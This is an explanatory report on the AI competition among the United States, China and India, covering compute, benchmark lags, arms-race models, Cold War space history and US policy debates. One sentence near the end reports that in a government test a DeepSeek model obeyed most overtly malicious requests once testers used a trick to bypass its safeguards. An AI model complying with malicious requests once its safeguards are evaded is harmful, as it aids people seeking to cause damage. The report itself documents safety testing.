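# The race between countries to build transformative AI: the United States, China and India

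## What are countries competing for, and where do they stand?

Countries in the race to build transformative AI are competing to develop the most capable systems and to gain the most from them. The main competitors are the United States and China. India entered later and with much less money. The US and Chinese governments both describe AI as a contest. China's 2017 development plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (JPMorganChase, *Beyond the Benchmarks*, 2026), and the White House called its July 2025 plan "Winning the Race".

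People use several terms for what countries are competing to build. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, although definitions vary a good deal between authors. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "superintelligence" more loosely to mean advanced AI in general.

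Nobody can directly measure a country's distance from any of these, so comparisons rely on what exists now. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's app or interface.

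### Companies and governments

Companies build the frontier models. In the United States, theمain developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In China, they include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Governments supply money, permits, power and protection, and impose restrictions. The US government has eased permits for data centres while limiting chip exports to China and American investment in Chinese AI. China's government pushes whole industries to adopt AI, keeps American models out of the Chinese market and watches companies that try to move abroad. India's government buys chips and lets start-ups use them at subsidised rates.

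China's or America's position therefore depends on how one adds up its parts. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three leading American firms with a changing group of dozens in China. The United States has the best single model, but China appears to have more firms that could step in if its leader faltered. National totals also leave out business across borders. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Tencent has a deal to rent advanced chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of them in Norway.

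### The three countries in figures

No single body collects all the relevant numbers, and some of those below come from interested or second-hand sources. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) compares the best models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, reports compute shares estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), written for a market-news site, gathers investment totals from Stanford University and Goldman Sachs. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) covers electricity and researchers. Most of the Indian figures come from *India Is No Longer an AI Follower, but a Builder* (Mathur, 2026), by India's consul general in Shanghai.

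| Measure | United States | China | India | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Artificial Analysis score) | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | No frontier model; several government-backed models for Indian languages | November 2026, Ahmed; India: February 2026, Mathur |
| Share of the world's new AI computing power | About 72% | Under 10% | No comparable share; 38,000 high-end chips in the public programme | 2022 to June 2026, Banyan Hill; India: February 2026, Mathur |
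| Installed data-centre capacity | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW | 3.6 GW | May 2026, JPMorganChase |
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | No comparable figure | 2025, Heffernan |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies | $764 billion | $102 billion | No comparable figure; public programme of $1.2 billion over five years | 2026 projection, Heffernan; India: Mathur |
| Electricity generation | About half of China's | About twice America's | No comparable figure | 2026, Qian |
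| Talent | People of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of top researchers | More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree here | 1.25 million AI workers by 2027, on an industry projection | US: 2025, Qian; China: 2026, 80,000 Hours; India: Mathur |

The American lead over China in compute ranges from 1.7 to 1 to roughly 16 to 1, depending on what is counted. In data-centre capacity it is 1.7 to 1, but that figure covers buildings and their power supply regardless of the chips inside, and JPMorganChase cites an estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle. In the computing power of newly supplied AI chips, the lead is more than 7 to 1. Epoch worked this out largely from customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China received 18% of the chips by number,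 but they were weaker ones. The top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese labs, even including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. This comparison between labs seems the most relevant to who can train the next frontier model. The national gap is also growing. The United States took 60 to 63% of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

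Investment is similarly uneven. The United States leads China by 23 to 1 in private investment and by about 7.5 to 1 in capital spending by large companies. The first ratio probably exaggerates the lead, because it leaves out Chinese state money such as the $138 billion national venture fund that Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described to a US congressional committee. The second includes data centres and equipment that are also used for purposes other than AI.

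Electricity is the only row in the table where China is clearly ahead, and analysts disagree about how much this matters. JPMorganChase sees the widening energy gap as a real constraint on the American lead in hardware. Qian counters that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, that China has less electricity per person than the United States, and that power cannot replace missing chips. The disagreement is about which input will run short first. Chinese labs currently lack advanced chips and memory, so extra power does little for them beyond letting them run less efficient hardware. The surplus would matter much more if Chinese factories learned to make good chips in volume, or if American data centres could not connect to the grid.

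The talent row counts some people twice, because Chinese universities educate a large share of the world's best AI researchers and many of them then work in America. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. India's figure is a forecast by the trade body NASSCOM for the whole AI workforce, so it isn't comparable with the others. A million people who install and adapt AI systems cannot do the work of the few hundred who know how to train a frontier model.

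### How long is the American lead?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, when the data end, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Arguments about China often cite a shorter lag, also estimated by Epoch AI. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an estimated average of four months, or eight points on the index. This compares open with closed models, not Chinese with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because the strongest Chinese developers tend to publish their weights, but Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an interface, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model. If the leading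 Chinese company closed its best model, the gap between open and closed models would no longer indicate how far China lags.

The lag in months also depends on how it is measured. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch's data, between two American models, GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 that November). The lag is five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight measured from GPT-5. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 discusses this problem in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to compare smooth lines fitted to the scores. One can also estimate how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A follower improving at that pace would need about seven months to cover eight points (8 ÷ 14 ×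 12 ≈ 7), although the backward-looking estimate for the same gap was four months.

Governments have also run tests, mostly on hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested them on simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the long attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because its model did worse on the long attack than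 an American one that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, and warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

It also warned that open models might not repeat the jump that two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Later results suggest the warning was sensible. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. In late November, Ahmed reported that the overall gap could widen to nine months.

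Release dates probably make the American lead look shorter than it is, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead for this reason. That adjustment is one author's guess, and it starts from Epoch's estimate of seven months, so it does not independently confirm that estimate. A lead of six to nine months still seems most defensible for late 2026.

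Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, however, declared in spring 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", as quoted by Business Today (2026). The claim rests on a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models in March on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The models scored 1,503 and 1,464. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A 39-point difference implies that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, since 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56. The percentage gap depends on where the scale starts, so subtracting 1,000 from both scores would raise it to 8% without changing any prediction.

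Other percentage measures of the gap have a similar problem. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. Such figures shrink as benchmarks saturate, that is, as the best models approach full marks. If one model scores 98% on a test and another 96%, they may be nearly equal, or the first may be far better at problems that the test does not include. Comparisons based on ordinary users' preferences have a similar but milder limit, because two models can answer an everyday question equally well and still differ greatly on a week-long programming job.

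A lead in months also doesn't measure how widely each country's models are used. A company that doesn't need the newest capabilities loses nothing by using a model that is six months behind, and it may save a lot of money. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices like these help explain why, as Chan testified, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. An army or intelligence service seeking an advantage over a rival would care much more about a six-month lag.

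### How India can rank third without a frontier model

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool for 2025 ranks India third, behind the United States and China. Mathur, a diplomat with an interest in promoting the result, links it to progress in talent, research, start-ups, infrastructure and policy. A country can do well in all of these areas without training a model that competes with the best models.

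Suppose an index gives equal weight to those five headings, each scored out of 100. The numbers are invented, and Stanford uses its own indicators and weights. One country scores 80 for talent, 40 for research, 50 for start-ups, 15 for infrastructure and 65 for policy, an average of 50. Another scores 30, 60, 40, 50 and 45 in the same order, an average of 45. The first ranks higher, although the second has over three times the infrastructure score and would be much better equipped to train a large model.

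A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the countries are. India's 3.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity is more than Britain's 2.6, but only a fifteenth of America's. India's public programme has 38,000 chips, while the largest American data centres each hold hundreds of thousands. JPMorganChase calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race", which is accurate at the frontier. India's third place reflects a large and active AI sector, but for now that sector depends on foreign companies for the most capable models.

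## When does technological competition become an arms race or a space race?

Technological competition becomes an arms race when rivals build up military power mainly in response to each other. It becomes a space race when they compete to reach visible technical firsts, largely for prestige. Most technological competition is neither, since companies want customers, inventors want patents, and governments support both for reasons that have little to do with a rival's military.

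Politicians tend to conflate economic competition, arms races and space races when they talk about AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, cite the White House plan "Winning the Race", which promises economic and military benefits to whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem and compares this to winning the space race. A country could win one of these contests without winning the others.

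### Four kinds of competition

| Kind | Prize | What counts as finishing | Why rivals respond to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary economic competition | Customers and profits | Nothing; firms can compete indefinitely | A better or cheaper product takes sales away |
| Innovation race | Most of the reward from a discovery, such as a patent | Making the discovery first | Second place pays little |
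| Arms race | Security or military superiority | Nothing; it stops through agreement, exhaustion, collapse or war | The other side could use its weapons |
| Space race | Prestige | A first that everyone can see, such as a Moon landing | The other side's public success is humiliating |

In ordinary economic competition both sides can do well. An American and a Chinese company can each grow while selling similar AI models, and their customers benefit from lower prices. According to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026), Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues that the two countries can likewise compete on AI without one's gain being the other's loss.

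An innovation race is harsher. Suppose two equally capable firms compete for a patent worth $100 million, and the loser gets nothing. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can justify spending up to $50 million, and together they may spend as much as the patent is worth. A firm that falls far behind has good reason to give up, whereas a country that falls behind in an arms race usually doesn't, because it still needs protection.

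The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI has a finish line of either kind. Users switch easily between models, so being first brings little lasting market power, and rivals soon copy new methods. The main exception they consider is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself and a small lead grows into a large one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. That is a reasonable argument against a permanent lead, but a temporary one could still be very valuable to a government that feared attack. Arbel and Tokson also concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where much of the knowledge is manufacturing skill that outsiders find hard to copy.

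### The security dilemma

Countries can end up arming against each other even when none of them wants a war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the classic explanation. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to protect itself, and many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its trade routes open, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they overlooked how much their own navy already threatened German trade.

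The severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory or to hold one's own. The other is whether a state can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

The balance between offence and defence affects arms races mainly through cost. Suppose each country can offset every dollar its rival adds by spending 50 cents. If one adds $10 billion, the other responds with $5 billion, the first answers with $2.5 billion, and the additions keep shrinking, so their combined total approaches $20 billion. If each response instead has to be 20% larger than the last, the additions grow without limit, from $10 billion to $12 billion, $14.4 billion and so on. The balance also determines whether striking first is an advantage, which affects the risk of war in a crisis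 more than the size of the arsenals.

Jervis illustrates the other condition with nuclear missiles. Land-based missiles could destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos, so each side had to worry about how many the other built. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were unsuited to hunting other submarines. If both sides relied on them, either could build more without forcing the other to respond. Combining the two conditions gives four possible worlds.

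| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look the same | Most dangerous: arms races are likely and crises tempt both sides to strike first | The dilemma remains, but both sides may still be able to feel secure |
| Offence and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and so get some warning | Safest |

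Beliefs about these conditions matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, European leaders thought that offence had a large advantage, so they armed and mobilised. When war came, trenches and machine guns favoured defence. In Jervis's view, Europe could have been in the safest of the four worlds if its leaders had understood the technology they had.

AI probably belongs in the upper row. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an attacker exploit them, and an outsider who sees only the data centre cannot tell which its owner intends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. It is much less clear which column AI belongs in. The paper describes worries that AI will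 favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons, but also political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

Arming isn't always a mistake. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) discusses the work of another political scientist, Charles Glaser, who points out that making a rival less secure may deter it from attacking. The problem arises when the rival's response leaves both sides no safer than before, or worse off.

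### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described this process of action and reaction with two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. a and b measure fatigue, which is how much the cost of a country's existing arms holds back further arming. g and h stand for grievances, a constant pressure to arm regardless of what the rival does.

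At a balance point neither level is changing, so both right-hand sides equal zero. Solving for x gives x = (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl), and y has the same form with the countries swapped. When all the numbers are positive, the countries settle at this point if and only if the product of the two fatigue terms, ab, is greater than the product of the two reaction terms, kl.

Take a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. If k = l = 0.5, then ab − kl = 0.75, and each country settles at (10 + 5) ÷ 0.75 = 20. If k = l = 1.2, then ab − kl = −0.44, and the formula gives a meaningless −50. There is no level of arms at which the countries would stop. If both start from zero, each one's arms grow like this:

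| Time | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 319 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 2,680 |

Real countries would run out of money or go to war long before the growth in the right-hand column went much further. Richardson thought such growth could lead to war.

If k = l = 0, neither country reacts to the other, yet both still arm to a level of 10, so a build-up on both sides doesn't prove that they are in a race. If only one country reacts strongly, with k = 1.2 and l = 0.5, then kl is 0.6 and the two countries still settle, at levels of 55 and 37.5. Runaway escalation in this model depends on both reactions together, so a weak reaction from one country can offset a strong reaction from the other.

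Slow reactions can destabilize a pair of countries whose arms levels would otherwise settle. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) assumes that each country responds to past arms levels, because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory building all take time. For the example that settles at 20, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of π/3, or about 1.05. If time is in years, a lag of more than about 12.5 months stops the countries from settling, and the balance between them swings back and forth by growing amounts. The result is mathematical, and the paper includes no test of it on an actual pair of countries.

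Tests of Richardson's model have been disappointing. He fitted it to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the unstable version predicts. But Smith points out that spending can also grow this way because of a domestic arms industry, or because both countries are reacting to a third. Most surveys of the research find little evidence that any stable pair of Richardson equations describes how rivals' military spending interacts. India and Pakistan looked like a better fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time both became nuclear powers. The model is more useful for deciding what to look for than for forecasting.

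### Two games

Richardson said his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Game theory studies players who think about what the other will choose. In the tables below, countries A and B each choose to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is A's ranking of the outcome and the second is B's, with 4 the best and 1 the worst.

Prisoner's dilemma:

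| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is not a Nash equilibrium, because either country could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing.

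Trust dilemma:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Jervis illustrates the game with Rousseau's story, in which the hunters all eat well if they cooperate, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. The game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, because neither country gains by abandoning either one alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

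We can calculate how much trust the countries need by treating the numbers as amounts of value instead of rankings. If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better if p is above one half. If being the only one not racing is more dangerous, so that the 1 becomes −2, A needs to be more than 80% sure that B will restrain itself. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and this calculation shows why. A country may race even if it prefers mutual restraint and believes that its rival probably does too.

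In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no level of trust makes restraint the better choice, because each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. But if the rivals expect to keep facing each other indefinitely, each can make its future restraint depend on the other's, and cooperation becomes possible.

Officials can also persuade themselves to race by not considering mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the case in which neither did. It concluded that Britain should build.

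### The missile gap

The United States built up its nuclear forces around 1960 partly in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missile production, and some American forecasts predicted that he would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower. The United States was ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Pressure from the air force and Congress, as well as fear of the Soviet Union, helped to set that number.

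Richardson's equations show how such a mistake can spread. In the earlier stable case, both countries settle at 20. If A always believes B has 20 more than it really has, this adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 to A's equation, which has the same effect as doubling A's grievances. A now settles at 33.3 and B, which makes no mistake, at 26.7. B has armed further only because A did, but A's analysts will see Soviet-style growth in B's arms and feel that they were right to be alarmed.

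The Soviet Union also built up its missile force during the 1960s, and by the early 1970s it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Moscow had other reasons too, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The missile gap was imaginary, but it was still part of an arms race because each government was responding to the threat it thought it faced. Arbel and Tokson fear something similar with AI. If officials describe AI development as a race, each country's investment will look aggressive to the other and the description may become true.

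### From Sputnik to the Moon

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a modified version of its first intercontinental missile. The launch was a scientific triumph and evidence that Soviet rockets might be able to reach American cities. The United States built missiles in response to the military threat, and in 1958 Congress created NASA, a civilian space agency, in response to the embarrassment. The arms race and the space race shared much of their technology from then on, but they had different aims.

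The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961. Within days President Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space project with dramatic results in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. A Moon landing suited him partly because neither country yet had a big enough rocket, so the Soviet head start counted for less. The Soviet leadership did not formally decide to land a cosmonaut on the Moon until 1964, and its Moon rocket failed on all four test launches. American astronauts landed on 20 July 1969, at great expense and after fatal accidents in both countries' programmes.

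The space race had a finish line, and the contest eased after the United States reached the Moon. NASA cancelled its last three planned landings, the Soviet Union turned to space stations and denied for years that it had been racing to the Moon, and in 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The nuclear arms race had no finish line, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. Arbel and Tokson accept that "race" may have been a fair word for the contest in space, which ended with a flag on the Moon, but argue that AI has no equivalent. A country could announce a finish line, such as the first AGI, but its rivals could deny that anyone had crossed it because definitions of AGI vary so much.

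### China and India in space

China and India both reached space after the superpowers had achieved the most famous firsts, and they mostly followed their own programmes. China launched its first satellite in 1970. In 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, its government approved a plan for human spaceflight that would begin with crewed flights, then move to small laboratories and finally a permanent space station. The first Chinese astronaut flew in 2003, 42 years after Gagarin, and China completed its station in 2022. A country racing the United States for firsts would probably have moved faster. A 2011 American law did affect the programme by largely preventing NASA from working directly with China, but China had planned its own station almost 20 years earlier.

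It is less clear whether the United States and China are now racing each other to the Moon. China plans to land astronauts there by 2030, and American officials say they want to return first, so the United States is racing China. But China's plan continues a lunar programme it has pursued in stages since 2004, so the plan alone does not show that China is responding to the United States.

India's space programme began with practical aims. Its founder, Vikram Sarabhai, said in the 1960s that India had no fantasy of competing with rich countries in crewed flight or in exploring the Moon and planets. He wanted satellites for communications, weather forecasting and education. In 1975 India used a borrowed NASA satellite to broadcast educational television to about 2,400 villages.

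Prestige became more important later. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014, before China did, and in 2023 made the first landing near the Moon's south pole. Indian politicians celebrated both as national victories. India announced its first Moon mission in August 2003, several months before the Chinese government approved its own, which doesn't fit a simple story of India chasing China. Chinese scientists had already discussed their plans in public, however.

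Competition in anti-satellite weapons is closer to an arms race. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007. Indian defence officials then called for a similar capability, and India tested one in 2019. So two countries can compete militarily in one part of a technology while running largely independent programmes in another, and a single label for the whole relationship would hide this difference.

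### What would make AI competition an arms race?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* applies to AI a test for arms races that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. In an arms race, the military spending of two or more countries grows abnormally fast at the same time, because of military competition rather than domestic pressures. The countries must also have closely linked foreign and defence policies and roughly comparable capabilities. Wallace considered spending growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal, whereas in an arms race it exceeds 10% and may reach 20 to 25%.

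AI clearly failed this test when the article appeared. One estimate put AI research and development at $5 billion of an American defence budget of more than $700 billion in 2020, or about 0.7%. That figure is out of date, but the test would be slow to detect an AI arms race anyway. Doubling military AI spending in a year would have added only 0.7% to the defence budget. To raise the budget's growth from 5% to 10% by itself, AI spending would have had to increase eightfold, to $40 billion. Defence budgets also exclude spending by private companies, which pay for most AI development, even if an army later uses the results.

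CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* objects to the term "arms race" altogether, because AI is not a weapon and having the best AI does not guarantee a strategic advantage. That is a good reason not to count every data centre as an armament, but there could still be an arms race in military uses of AI, or in the computing power that armies and intelligence services rely on.

To call the AI competition between two countries an arms race, one would have to observe all of the following:

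1. Both governments are acquiring AI for military power. They have chips, models and staff under military or intelligence control, or firm arrangements to use those of private companies. Commercial data centres alone do not qualify.
2. The build-up is unusually fast by the standards of the two countries' earlier military programmes. The relevant figures are those for AI itself, because total defence spending can hide rapid growth from a small base.
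3. Each government sees the other's AI as a threat to its security. The threat need not be real, as the missile gap showed, but officials have to believe in it. Fear of losing export sales is not enough.
4. Each government changes its plans when it learns something new about the other's. Budget decisions and internal documents are better evidence than speeches, since, as CEPA notes, politicians often talk of arms races to win more money or to criticise whoever is in office.
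5. The response runs in both directions. If one country reacts to the other while the other follows a plan of its own, only one of them is racing.
6. Domestic causes cannot explain most of the build-up. Companies seek profits, officials defend their budgets, and governments want economic growth whether or not they have a rival. A setback on one side is a useful test: if the other carries on exactly as before, rivalry was probably not what drove it.

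## Is the United States racing China, or are its companies racing each other?

The US government says it is racing China, but the leading American companies are mostly racing each other. These companies pay for nearly all frontier development and decide when to release their models, and their closest competitors are also American. The government cites the contest with China when it limits chip exports or declines to regulate. Several researchers think officials took the idea of a race with China from companies that profit from it.

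### The official case for winning

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes the plan as calling it "imperative" that America and its allies win. The plan proposes to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster, discourage states from regulating AI and have the government, especially the military, buy more AI.

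The idea that the United States is racing China to AGI is older than the second Trump administration. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Biden's officials limited chip exports to China partly because they believed the first country to reach AGI might gain irreversible dominance. But several of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon. David Sacks, who was his leading AI adviser, defines winning as having the world run on American technology instead of Chinese.

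Trump describes AI as a race against China. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). He softened a little in November, telling CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Eleven days after that interview aired, at a summit in Shenzhen, he rejected "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)).

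The serious argument behind these remarks is that rules binding only American companies would let China overtake them without making the world safer, but this depends on what China's own rules are. China does have guardrails, although Trump told CBS that it has none, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Chinese regulators at one point required each company to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before approving a model for public use, according to *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. The regulators have since simplified the process, and many of China's rules concern censorship, so the rules may do little about the dangers that worry Amodei.

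Arbel and Tokson, writing in Lawfare, also object to the conclusion. They agree that American superiority in AI has some value, but they don't think it justifies abandoning the cost-benefit analysis governments apply to every other technology.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a much more detailed case for an American lead. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for the competition at that point.

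In the scenario it favours, the United States stops Chinese labs from smuggling advanced chips or renting them abroad. It also tightens limits on chip-making machines, promotes American AI overseas and punishes unauthorised distillation, in which Chinese labs use fake accounts to train their models on the outputs of American ones. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI and fix flaws in their software before Chinese hackers have equally good tools.

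In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, which more than makes up for the small gap in capability. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services across much of the developing world, and Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure in America and elsewhere.

The favoured scenario would require a much larger lead than America has now. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a lead of 12 to 24 months would equal 14 to 28 points, compared with about 7 to 10 points for the lead of six to nine months in late 2026. Anthropic thinks chips can make up the difference. It cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods,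 and this advantage should compound as AI models take over more of the research.

Anthropic's safety argument is that if Chinese labs are level or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will be afraid to regulate. Chinese labs also publish less about safety. Only three of the 13 leading ones had released any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

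The weak point is that a company has to worry about its nearest competitor, whichever country that competitor is in. Suppose an American lab is 18 months ahead of China but two months ahead of another American lab. It can spend only two months on extra testing before it loses first place. In Anthropic's favoured scenario, several labs share the frontier, all of them American, so most of the pressure would remain. Anthropic could answer that the government would then be free to regulate because it would no longer fear falling behind. That is possible, but in September Trump was already saying that America was ahead, and his stated reason for not slowing down was to keep that lead.

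The paper also says little about how China would react to falling two years behind. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma and so helping to create the danger he fears. Anthropic points out that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the export controls began. But a government that expects never to catch up might do more than build chip factories. Anthropic believes safety talks would go best if America had a large lead, but Beijing might see an agreement reached on those terms as a way to keep China weak.

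Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. Chip controls hold back its cheaper Chinese competitors, restrictions on distillation protect its product, and promoting American AI abroad enlarges its market. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and Amodei's call to slow down would presumably cost Anthropic some sales, but it is a good reason to look for outside evidence. There is some on chips. Chan, who has no product to protect, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that export controls are slowing Chinese labs in the near term, although he thinks they also encourage China to build its own supply chain.

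### Who benefits from talk of a race?

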